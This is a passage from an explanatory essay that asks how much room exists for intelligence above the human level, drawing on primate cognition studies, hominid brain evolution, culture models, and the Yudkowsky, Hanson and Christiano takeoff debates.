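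Generality beyond the human level might also have no use. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that human-level abstraction is enough to understand every important technology that physics allows. People seem able to grasp every future technology they can imagine, which he rightly treats as weak evidence for this, because they probably would not imagine a technology they could not grasp.

### Language and cumulative culture

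Joseph Henrich, whose model showed how small groups can lose skills, gives individual brains much less of the credit. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his view that human brilliance comes from people sharing information in communities and across generations. His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) includes the case of Robert Burke and William Wills, whose expedition ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people there ate a fern called nardoo, which is safe only after careful preparation. Burke and Wills ate it too but skipped some of the steps, which probably left them short of vitamin B1, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers' brains were no worse than those of the Yandruwandha, but the explorers lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to build up.

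The book also has a thought experiment that makes the argument exact. In a population of "Geniuses", each person has a 10 percent chance of working out a certain invention alone, and one friend to learn from. In a population of "Butterflies", the chance is only 0.1 percent, but each person has ten friends. In both populations, a person whose friend has the invention learns it half the time. If *a* is the chance of inventing alone and *k* the number of friends, the share *p* of people who have the invention settles where

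*p* = *a* + (1 − *a*)[1 − (1 − *p*/2)^*k*]

For the Geniuses, *p* is 18 percent. For the Butterflies it is 99.9 percent, although they are a hundred times worse at inventing.

The equation also gives a sudden jump as Butterflies gain friends.

| Friends per Butterfly | Share who have the invention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

The jump comes when each person who knows the invention passes it on to more than one other person on average, just as a disease spreads once each patient infects more than one other. If each friend has a 50% chance of learning it, a person needs more than two friends. A slight improvement in memory or sociability could take a species past this threshold, and its knowledge would then grow enormously even though its members were hardly any cleverer than before.

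Culture can't be the whole explanation, since a species also needs brains that can use the knowledge it passes on. Yudkowsky imagines a device that transfers skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, and an objector who says the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. If the objector is right, communication and individual intelligence are each useless without the other. It then makes no more sense to ask what share of civilization comes from each than to ask what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

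### Apes and two-year-olds

If social learning was the decisive difference, young children should be ahead of apes in social skills before they are ahead in anything else. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should be ahead in everything by about the same amount. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half.

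Every participant took the same 16 tests, which lasted three to five hours in total over several days. Ten were tests of dealing with the physical world, such as finding a reward after an experimenter moved its hiding place, choosing the larger of two quantities, and reaching food with a stick. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, using an experimenter's cue to find a reward, and following someone's gaze.

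On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both answered about 68 percent correctly, and orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tests, children scored about 74 percent and the apes 33 to 36 percent. Guessing could produce a correct answer on some tests but not on others, so the percentages themselves mean little, but the pattern is clear. Chimpanzees did better than children at using a stick and at adding quantities together, while children did better on most of the tests of cause and effect. Children also beat both kinds of ape on five of the six social tests.

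The social tests may have been unfair to the apes, because they had to read signals from a human, a member of another species, while the children did not. Herrmann's team reduced this problem, but couldn't remove it, by choosing apes that had grown up in close contact with human carers.

The ages matter even more, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers who had been using language for about a year. A toddler who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee at physical reasoning still has most of their mental development ahead. Some of the later progress comes from school and other people, but some may come from the brain maturing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that social skills develop unusually early in humans, but weaker evidence that culture explains why adult humans are better engineers than adult apes.

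Researchers could in theory compare ordinary adults with adults who grew up without any culture, but the few known cases are tragedies. Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation, never fully learned a language. She had also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can tell how much of her disability came from the lack of language.

### Whether culture can take off twice

*How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay that its author labels free speculation, considers what a cultural threshold would mean for AI. It supposes that humans have an inborn ability to use complex language but are otherwise only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Because a species can acquire language only once, the vast difference between what humans and apes have achieved would be no reason to expect an equally vast difference between AI and humans. In that case, the essay predicts AI geniuses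 but not AI gods.

Yudkowsky had already answered this argument by saying that humans may be only just across the threshold of communication. People can't transfer a complete skill to someone else. An expert surgeon has to describe and demonstrate the work, and the student needs years to learn it. AIs could copy a trained mind in full, and he imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who share their thoughts. One commenter on the essay makes a similar point and adds that AIs might also merge two minds. The essay's author agrees that these would be large advantages. But he thinks their source matters, because people could limit what a group of moderately intelligent AIs can do by controlling how its members interact.

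Yudkowsky also gives the best counterargument to his own reply, which is that the first small amount of shared knowledge might be worth far more than all later improvements in sharing. Among the Butterflies, going from one friend to ten makes an invention about 500 times as common, but going from ten to a thousand makes almost no difference because nearly everyone already has it.

But this applies to an invention that learners pick up half the time. If they pick up a harder skill from a given friend only one time in 20, it spreads widely only when people have more than 20 friends to learn from. So better copying keeps bringing harder skills within reach, even after easy ones have spread to everyone. The history of printing gives some support to this. Printing with movable type came to Europe more than 4,000 years after people began writing, and Yudkowsky asks why it seems to have had such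 large effects if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit of sharing knowledge.

Direct copying would also save time. A scientist may spend 25 years learning before making a first discovery, and most of that knowledge is lost when the scientist dies. A copied mind would start work fully trained. So under the cultural explanation, intelligence could still go well beyond the human level, though groups of minds would have more room to improve than any single mind.

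### A larger capacity for information

Cantlon and Piantadosi reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human uniqueness to one special adaptation such as grammar, imitation or an understanding of other minds. Researchers disagree about which adaptation it was, and a special faculty for grammar would not explain why people are also good at making tools. Other animals also show at least a little of nearly every proposed ability. For example, chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation to each other.

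They propose that humans differ from other primates in information capacity, which they define as the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between its parts. This fits the evidence that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, and many experiments in which people and other animals do the same task at very different speeds.

| Task | People | Other animals |
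|---|---|---|
| Learn to pick the odd one out of three objects (trials needed for 90% accuracy) | 203 at ages 3 to 5; 96 at age 6 | 2,208 for chimpanzees; 3,508 for monkeys |
| Learn to tell sequences apart (trials needed for 90% accuracy) | 30 | 400 for macaques |
| Repeat a series of locations (longest series reliably above chance) | 6 | 3 or 4 for baboons |
| Recall where six numerals flashed on a screen (accuracy) | 80% | 65% for chimpanzees after a year of practice |

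Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a difference in amount could produce thoughts that other species never have, because a learner must hold enough items at once to detect a pattern. Someone who sees the letters *abbabbabb* can remember nine separate letters or a single rule, "*abb* three times". The rule is worth finding because it is shorter than the sequence and predicts what comes next. They used a computer model to compare sequences with the shortest rule that would produce each one. For very short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns became detectable once the learner could hold more than four or five items.

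A species whose memory grew from three items to seven would therefore start to notice rules it could never have found before, even though it still learned in the same way. The exact number of items needed depends on the model's basic operations, and real brains may have different ones. The general point is sound, because a learner has to see enough of a sequence for it to repeat.

If the capacity hypothesis is right that going from three items to seven made new kinds of thought possible, then a mind above humans that went from seven to a thousand could gain new kinds again. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend, which contradicts Deutsch. People get around the limit by writing things down and by combining several ideas into one, as the word "aunt" does with a set of family relationships. But notes help only after someone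 has guessed which facts belong together. There are about 41 billion possible groups of four among 1,000 facts, so a person could examine any one group on paper but could never go through them all.

A machine that can hold more items in memory also has many more combinations to search, so a hundredfold increase in memory would not necessarily make it a hundred times as good at finding patterns.

The weakest part of the case is that the children in these experiments already had language, which Cantlon and Piantadosi think increases capacity. Some of the human advantage in the table may therefore come from culture. Their prediction of continuity is also easy to satisfy, since any partial success by any animal supports it. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on the front of the brain in monkeys and humans, finds a continuum in basic functions. But it also finds that working memory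 is much more developed in humans, and it links the growth of the frontmost region to more abstract information processing, so more capacity may have come with some reorganisation.

The children in Herrmann's study were not ahead on the physical tests, but this may not count against the hypothesis. Those tests mostly measured what the participants could already do, while the experiments in the table mostly measured how quickly participants learned. Cantlon and Piantadosi also argue that social learning takes more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. In one study they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one or two steps of a puzzle, but only children copied all three. If they are right, a larger capacity could have produced the early social advantage, and culture could then have built on it.

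There is some evidence that people had enough mental capacity long before they used it fully. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks left by some of the first modern humans in central Europe. The marks could have encoded about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the accounting signs that preceded writing in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago, but nobody knows whether they meant anything. If the comparison holds, people probably didn't need better brains to develop writing later.

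### No general faculty at all

John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, thought that looking for a general ability was a mistake. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) states that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He describes the brain as a bundle of "idiot savants", each brilliant in its own area, such as judging distances or reading faces, and useless elsewhere. Adding more of them makes the whole mind more capable if the brain can tell which one to use. They can also conflict, as when Tooby found, halfway up a cliff, that his terror of falling interfered with his need to climb to safety.

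The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, lend the law some support. They show that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose someone sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess a third. There are eight possible three-digit sequences, and any rule for guessing is right for exactly four of them. "Repeat the last digit" works for 000, 011, 100 and 111.

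But the real world doesn't contain all possible problems in equal numbers. Objects keep their shape, causes come before effects, and the same few physical laws apply everywhere. A method that exploits these regularities can do better than other methods on nearly every problem anyone meets, and do worse only on problems that are close to random.

Game-playing programs are another difficulty for the iron law. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play draughts. The companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that the method behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, also worked for Atari video games and for chess, where it broke records. Each trained program was still a specialist, but the same method could be used to learn several games, so the iron law is plausible for finished skills and much less so for ways of learning. People who do well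 on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which would be surprising if being clever about one thing usually made people stupid about another.

Tooby's view would rule out a single quantity called intelligence that engineers could keep increasing, but it would not put humans near the limit of what minds can do. He thought natural selection had produced only a tiny subset of the possible programs, because it kept only those that helped animals leave descendants. Engineers could add a limitless number of new specialized programs, some of which would detect relationships in the world that no one has ever perceived.

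### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public over whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion." He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

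Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people invented chess, science and jet airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

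Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest human player. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, it has limited time, memory and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

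A calculation supports their last point. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts must cover about a billion combinations. Most such rules can't be described more briefly than by listing every answer. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that human memory holds about a billion bits, so one such rule would fill a person's memory. A rule for 40 facts would fill the memories of about a thousand people.

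However, no computer could learn most rules with a few hundred facts either, and almost none of these rules describe anything in nature. They therefore don't show that human intelligence is narrow in any sense that matters for building a civilization. Hassabis's defence, on the other hand, is too permissive, because with unlimited time and memory Yudkowsky's immortal mouse is general too.

Neither argument undermines general intelligence in the sense usually meant in this debate. People clearly have more of it than chimpanzees, whether or not "general" is the best word. LeCun's position also doesn't imply that machines will stop near the human level. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for systems that can learn to outperform humans at any important human task and can also do useful things that humans can't. They expect specialised systems to reach this goal first, since a system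 that divides its resources among unrelated tasks has less for each.

### One-time and repeatable gains

Yudkowsky combines the doubts about further gains into a single argument before he answers it. On this argument, humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees mainly because there are many of them, they share what they know, and they crossed a threshold of abstraction that lets some of them learn algebra. Bigger brains and better neural algorithms would then explain little of the difference, and there would be no reason to expect further improvements in either to lift an AI as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

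He replies that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but inventions keep coming. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed important thresholds. He doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way over any of them, and doubts even more that there are no thresholds left to cross. Further thresholds could include the ability to upgrade one's own brain and the ability to carry out very long chains of reasoning without error.

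This reply extends the timing argument from civilization to every other threshold, but it works only for abilities that can keep improving after the threshold is crossed. It applies to memory and the sharing of knowledge, but not to universality as Deutsch describes it, because a mind that could understand everything would have no room to improve, however recently it had gained that ability. The evidence supports differences of degree better than it supports universality. Children and apes differ in how fast they learn and how much they can hold in mind, and adults run into the same kinds of limits at a higher level. No experiment has shown a point beyond which those limits stop mattering.

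| Candidate for the decisive step | Is the gain repeatable? | Implied headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | No | None in what a mind can understand in principle, but a great deal in speed, memory and accuracy |
| Generality in degrees | Yes | Probably large, up to minds that can redesign their own ways of thinking |
| Language and cumulative culture | The first take-off is not, but improvements in copying and sharing are | Modest for a single mind, large for groups that can copy skills directly |
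| Information capacity | Yes, perhaps with shrinking returns | Large, including patterns too complex for people to notice |
| A bundle of specialised programs | Yes, one domain at a time | Very large in some domains and small in others |

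## What hominid evolution shows about the returns on better brains

Memory, learning speed and the ability to share knowledge can all improve more than once, but each improvement might bring less than the one before (diminishing returns). If this was already happening in hominid brains when *Homo sapiens* appeared, minds much better than ours might be very hard to get, however close humans are to the threshold. Yudkowsky argues that hominid history shows no sign of diminishing returns. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape that walked upright.

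### The record in the skulls

Fossil skulls show roughly how brain volume changed, although some of these figures come from only one or two specimens.

| Species | Years ago | Typical brain volume (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus*, perhaps the earliest known hominid | 7 million | 360 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton Lucy | 3.9 to 2.9 million | 450 |
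| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.5 million | 600 |
| Early African *Homo erectus* | 1.8 to 1.5 million | 850 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000 to 300,000 | 1,200 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,400 |
| *Homo sapiens* from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco | 300,000 | 1,400 |
| People today | | 1,350 |

In the 1.5 million years after Lucy, who lived 3.2 million years ago, hominid brains grew by about 400 cubic centimetres, or 89 percent. In the next 1.4 million years they grew by about 550 cubic centimetres, or 65 percent. Growth therefore sped up in absolute terms but slowed a little in percentage terms. Percentages may be the fairer measure, because larger brains also tend to vary more in size, which gives selection more variation to act on. Neither measure shows anything like a tenfold slowdown. Püschel and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the growth happened gradually within species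 rather than in jumps when new species appeared.

Behaviour is harder to measure than brain volume. Yudkowsky admits to some hand-waving when he says that tools, campfires and throats suited to speech seem to have improved at a steady or slightly increasing pace. Stone tools don't fit this pattern well. The hand axe appeared about 1.76 million years ago, and hominids kept making it with modest changes for more than a million years, while their brains grew by hundreds of cubic centimetres. Either the extra brain tissue was useful for something else, or better tools required knowledge that nobody had yet built up.

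Yudkowsky says human brains are four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but the ratio is about 3.5, since chimpanzee brains have a volume of about 390 cubic centimetres. A summary in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a figure of three times, but that is relative to a typical primate of human body size.

The correction slightly strengthens Yudkowsky's argument that hominids reached our level of intelligence without their brains growing a hundredfold. Returns could still diminish more mildly than that. Going from 390 to 1,350 cubic centimetres is about 1.8 doublings. If every doubling adds the same amount of ability, another gain as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans would require a brain of about 4,700 cubic centimetres, and a third would require about 16,000.

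### The brain's energy budget

Yudkowsky makes a more careful argument about energy. An animal can use a unit of energy in its brain, its immune system or elsewhere in its body. If the unit would add more to fitness in the immune system, individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems leave more offspring, and the species changes in that direction. Each further unit adds less to fitness in the immune system, until the last unit adds the same amount in both places and the species is in balance.

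Suppose a mutation gives the brain a better algorithm, which does the same work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If a hunter can already outwit every deer, more thinking adds nothing, so the brain should shrink, freeing the spare energy for other organs. The brain should also shrink if more thinking would be useful but extra neurons would add very little of it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second case with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work. The first hot dog also takes one unit, the second takes two, the third three, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. Even if buns took no work, 54 units would not be enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs take 55.

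Hominid brains grew instead of shrinking, and Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. The Jevons paradox in economics is similar. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it in total. A larger brain can also make the next improvement in its algorithm more valuable, because the improvement applies to more neurons.

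A little algebra shows how much this rules out. Let *E* be the energy the brain uses and *a* the cognitive work it gets from each unit, so that the total work is *W* = *aE*. Let *B*(*W*) be the fitness that this work brings, and *c* the fitness that one more unit of energy would add elsewhere in the body. The species is in balance when

*a* *B*′(*aE*) = *c*

The left side is the fitness gained by giving the brain one more unit of energy. The table shows how the brain's share of energy changes after the mutation, if *c* stays the same.

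| How fitness depends on cognitive work | New share of the body's energy |
|---|---|
| It rises with the square root of *W* | 21.1% |
| It rises with the logarithm of *W* | 20% |
| It approaches a ceiling, as −1/*W* does | 19.5% |
| More work than before adds nothing | 19% |

Returns diminish in all four cases, but the brain still grows in the first. If better algorithms caused hominid brains to grow, returns diminished more slowly than on a logarithmic curve. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that returns did not fall sharply, but it does not rule out diminishing returns.

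The argument assumes that brain size stayed close to the balance point, which is reasonable for size even if evolving populations often fail to reach the best design. Hominid brains grew by about 0.3 cubic centimetres per thousand years, or roughly 0.0025 standard deviations of brain volume among living people. Selection could produce a thousand years of that growth in a single generation if half of the variation in brain volume is heritable and people have 0.5 percent more children for each additional standard deviation. Brain size could therefore keep up with a moving balance point, and its slow growth suggests that the balance point moved slowly.

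But changes other than better algorithms could also have increased the optimal brain size. Meat and cooking may have made energy easier to get, which would lower *c*. In the logarithmic case, halving *c* doubles the size of the brain with no change in the algorithm. Life could also have become harder in ways that made thinking more valuable. Either explanation weakens Yudkowsky's case that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic, because brains would have grown slowly if these conditions changed slowly.

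The balance of costs and benefits could also favour smaller brains. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominid from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres and lived until at least 60,000 years ago. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, its brain had shrunk by about half. Food was probably scarcer on the island, and there were fewer predators to outwit.

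### Rewards for a small lead

The energy argument measures costs and benefits in fitness, while the threshold debate is about intelligence. Yudkowsky distinguishes how much ability a larger brain adds from how many offspring that ability adds. Great ability need not lead to many offspring; von Neumann, whom many of his colleagues considered the cleverest person they knew, had only one child.

Competition for mates could turn a small gain in intelligence into a large gain in fitness. If most females in a group choose the wittiest male, a male who is only 1 percent wittier than his rivals may father several times as many children. Selection would then keep favouring larger brains even if each extra cubic centimetre added very little wit, so brain growth would not be good evidence of strong cognitive returns.

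Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that the more such competition drove brain growth, the less we should expect from extra intelligence on a problem like working out how a protein folds, where being slightly ahead of someone else brings no special reward. But he thinks explaining away the whole trend requires a strained reading of the evidence, given how much more people can do than chimpanzees.

A mathematical model published by González-Forero and Gardner in 2018 gives him some independent support. It calculates how much energy hominids should put into their brains under different conditions. The model came closest to human brain and body sizes when 60 percent of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food, 30 percent involved cooperation, and 10 percent involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals did not help explain human brain size. The result depends on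 assumptions about how much energy brains use and how skills improve with practice, but it makes an escalating competition to outwit rivals a less likely explanation for most of the growth in brain size.

Stronger selection could also hide diminishing returns. As hominids came to depend more on their intelligence, differences in brains probably mattered more for survival and mating. If selection on brains became ten times as strong but brains kept improving at the same rate, the same amount of selection would be producing only a tenth as much improvement.

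Yudkowsky replies that the benefit of each mutation can't have fallen very far, or evolution would almost have stopped, since mutations with small advantages rarely spread and do so slowly. This is a good argument about new mutations, especially when later ones depend on earlier ones. It is weaker for a trait like brain volume. Selection can increase brain volume by making many existing variants slightly more common, so the returns on size could have fallen a long way before growth stopped.

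### Brain growth stopped

Brain volume seems to have stopped growing at about the time *Homo sapiens* appeared. The people at Jebel Irhoud had brains at least as large as ours, and Neanderthal brains were similar in size. So were those of the Denisovans, another extinct group of humans, judging by the Harbin skull from north-eastern China, which researchers identified as Denisovan in 2025 and which had a brain volume of about 1,420 cubic centimetres. The three groups had separated more than 500,000 years ago, when a typical hominid brain was smaller. Their brains therefore probably grew separately and stopped at about the same size, which would be unlikely unless all three faced similar limits.

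Yudkowsky concedes that returns may have fallen in recent prehistory. A better algorithm might have led the brain to use less energy rather than more, which would mean that either extra intelligence was adding less fitness or extra brain tissue was adding less intelligence. He points out that people could still have become more intelligent during this period.

Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz found in 2018 that the earliest *Homo sapiens* had brains as large as ours but longer and lower, and that the rounder modern shape appeared gradually, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The change could reflect better organisation inside the brain, but we can't tell from skulls whether it made anyone cleverer.

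Further growth in brain volume was probably adding less to fitness by the time *Homo sapiens* appeared. This is a problem for the claim by Technically Exists that evolution was improving brains too quickly to have stopped just as civilization began, because volume had stopped growing almost 300,000 years before the first farms. The limit may have come from the energy supply or from the difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads, in which case it is weak evidence about how much intelligence a larger brain would have added. If extra neurons had become almost useless, that would be much stronger evidence against there being much room for intelligence above the human level.

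### Why no other species is close

Yudkowsky also points out that humans have no close competitors in intelligence. By comparison, millions of species are poisonous, and none has poison so much better than its rivals' that it has taken over. If better brains had become much harder to evolve, he would expect the leading species to have slowed down and others to have caught up. Full grammar should have taken much longer to evolve than protolanguage, in which speakers put words together without grammar, so chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage while hominids were still evolving grammar.

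But humans had close competitors until recently. About 100,000 years ago, modern humans shared the world with Neanderthals and Denisovans, whose brains were as large as theirs. If better brains brought diminishing returns, we would expect to find several species or groups at nearly the same level. Modern humans interbred with both groups and may have outcompeted them, which could be why humans are alone today. A slightly more intelligent species can use its lead against every rival it meets, whereas a snake with slightly better venom doesn't usually drive other venomous animals to extinction.

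The argument also assumes that selection favoured greater intelligence in the other species. *Homo naledi*, a hominid from South Africa, still had a brain of only about 500 to 600 cubic centimetres some 300,000 years ago, so even among hominids the benefits of a larger brain did not always outweigh the drawbacks. Chimpanzees may have remained less intelligent than humans because greater intelligence would not have helped them enough in the forest, regardless of how hard it was to evolve.

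### A change in what selection favoured

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of this objection in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), which the LessWrong post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes and examines. He argued that the skills that made humans powerful are of little use to a chimpanzee. It has no need for science, and teaching others hardly increases the number of its offspring. Selection can't favour a skill just because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group.

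Small genetic changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at using technology or accumulating culture might therefore have been available for millions of years without spreading. Once such skills became useful to individuals, selection could have improved them quickly. On this view, the huge gap between chimpanzees and humans reflects a change in what selection favoured, so we can't conclude from it that ability rises steeply with each improvement to the brain.

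A reader illustrates this with an analogy in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Someone who has studied physics for years decides to learn abstract algebra and picks it up very fast. A graph of their skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because they had not tried to learn it before. Their knowledge of physics, and of the mathematics it uses, had been growing steadily.

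Christiano's explanation works only if simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which the post gives a probability of about 50 percent. It lists three possible reasons why other animals have so little culture, with a very rough probability that each is the main one: selection may not have favoured cultural skills directly (45 percent), these skills may be of little use to a species that is not already clever and sociable (40 percent), or they may be too complex for such a species to evolve (15 percent).

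The first reason fits Christiano's view best. Language is useless to the first animal that can speak if no other animal understands it, and listeners need some protection against lies. But cooperation has evolved in many animals despite similar problems, often among close relatives first. According to the post, it is therefore puzzling that simple forms of culture didn't spread in the same way, if they would have been so useful.

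The second reason would mean that the usefulness of better brains really does jump. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, it lasts for about ten rounds of copying on average, counting the one that fails. At 95 percent it lasts for 20, and at 99 percent for 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. Another reader objects that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so different skills would become lasting at different levels of ability, and the total number of skills might rise smoothly.

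Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that nothing had selected early humans for building nuclear reactors either. Their brains evolved for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, yet the same kind of brain can also handle nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. A fairly small number of genetic changes must have improved performance in many domains at once.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a change in selection explains the whole gap. It shows that broad gains were possible, but not how much each change added. Christiano is right that comparing the achievements of humans and chimpanzees is a poor way to measure those contributions, since chimpanzees were never selected for most of the things being compared.

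### Brains or culture

By 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky already disagreed about the gap. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guesses at a series of improvements that each made the next one more useful or easier to reach. Apes that were good at predicting others became better at understanding their own minds. This helped them put one thought inside another, which made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded individuals who could outwit others, and wit then became attractive in a mate. Yudkowsky argues that progress could speed up in this way even if selection didn't.

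Hanson credits shared culture. Once hominids could pass on what they learned, useful discoveries accumulated and the hominid population grew. He estimates that farming made growth about a hundred times faster, and thinks that the arrival of humans, farming and industry all raised the growth rate by similar factors (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Farming and industry did this without any known improvement in the brain. That makes it easier to believe that the first speedup also came mostly from a better way of accumulating knowledge, and that individual hominids had become only a little cleverer.

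Yudkowsky doubts that growth is a good measure of ability. He imagines a new kind of wolf that needs 10 percent more energy but is 20 percent better at hunting. Its genes could spread through the species even though the same prey would then support fewer wolves. He also doubts that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking. He thinks farming mattered because it led to trade, written records of debts, and specialists who could spend their lives on one subject. Hanson replied that writing probably didn't cause faster growth, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

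Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, takes a position close to Hanson's. Symbolic language lets any educated person learn about the history of life or the future of the universe, which no chimpanzee can do. Vinding calls having symbolic language a zero-to-one difference, which would make it a one-time gain and a bad guide to further improvements. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, similarly argues that humans jumped ahead by overcoming a handicap of other animals, which lose most of what they have learned when each generation dies.

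Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree less about the brain itself than their debate suggests. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes from an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. Evidence of an important architectural difference could change his mind. Yudkowsky's staircase is also a series of improvements to an ape's brain. They disagree about how much more intelligent those improvements made each individual. Ancient tools can't settle the question, because the hominids who made them had probably learned from others.

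## How close the human brain is to biological and physical limits

Hominid brains stopped growing about 300,000 years ago, possibly because they were already about as good as biology could make them. If so, humans are close to a biological ceiling, whether or not they are also close to the threshold of general intelligence. But that ceiling may be much lower than the ceiling for a machine.

### How close evolution gets to perfection

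Natural selection sometimes produces parts that leave little room for improvement. The human eye's rods, which we use to see in the dark, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. In 2016, Tinsley and colleagues tested whether people can notice one by asking them which of two moments had contained a photon. Participants were right only 51.6 percent of the time overall, but 60 percent when they felt confident. The rotating part of ATP synthase, the molecule that makes cells' chemical fuel, can also run in reverse as a motor. Toyabe and colleagues found in 2011 that this motor converts nearly all of the available energy into work.

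Nervous systems can be economical too. The neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* form 11 clusters along its body, which could be arranged in about 40 million orders. Christopher Cherniak reported in 1994 that the actual order needs the least wiring. But Kaiser and Hilgetag found in 2006 that moving individual neurons could shorten the worm's wiring by 48 percent, and that rearranging the areas of a macaque's cortex could shorten its wiring by 32 percent. They think the long connections are useful because signals pass through fewer cells. This may be right, but it is hard to test whether a brain is optimal, because almost any design looks good if we can choose afterwards what it was supposed to achieve.

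Other designs are clearly poor. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. Photosynthesis has had billions of years to improve, yet crops typically store about 1 percent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels capture about 20 percent.

The biological systems that come close to physical limits are mostly molecules and cells that have done one well-defined job for hundreds of millions of years. Whole organs do worse. The eye loses roughly nine in ten of the photons that reach it before a rod absorbs them. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and depends on many parts working together, so we should expect it to be further from physical limits than a rod is.

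### What limits a biological brain

A resting adult uses about 100 watts, and the brain accounts for about 20 of them, or some 400 kilocalories a day. The brain's share of the body's energy is highest in newborns, at around 60 percent. A baby's head also has to fit through a pelvis suited to walking upright.

Wiring would be a problem for a larger brain even with unlimited food and easier births. Communication uses 80 percent of the energy in the human cortex, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). Signals travel along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 percent faster.

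If a brain doubled in diameter, it would have eight times the volume. Its axons would have to be twice as long, so signals would have to travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. Doubling the width of an uninsulated axon raises its speed by only 40 percent, so it would have to be four times as wide. It would then fill 32 times as much space (twice the length and 16 times the cross-section). In axons with fatty insulation, speed rises roughly in proportion to width. But even these would each fill eight times as much space, so the larger brain would have no room for more long axons than before.

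In real brains, axons get thicker as the brain gets larger, but not by enough to prevent longer delays. Large brains also group neurons with similar functions into modules, with few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi therefore thinks that a brain may have many specialised areas just because it is large, and isn't necessarily cleverer for having them.

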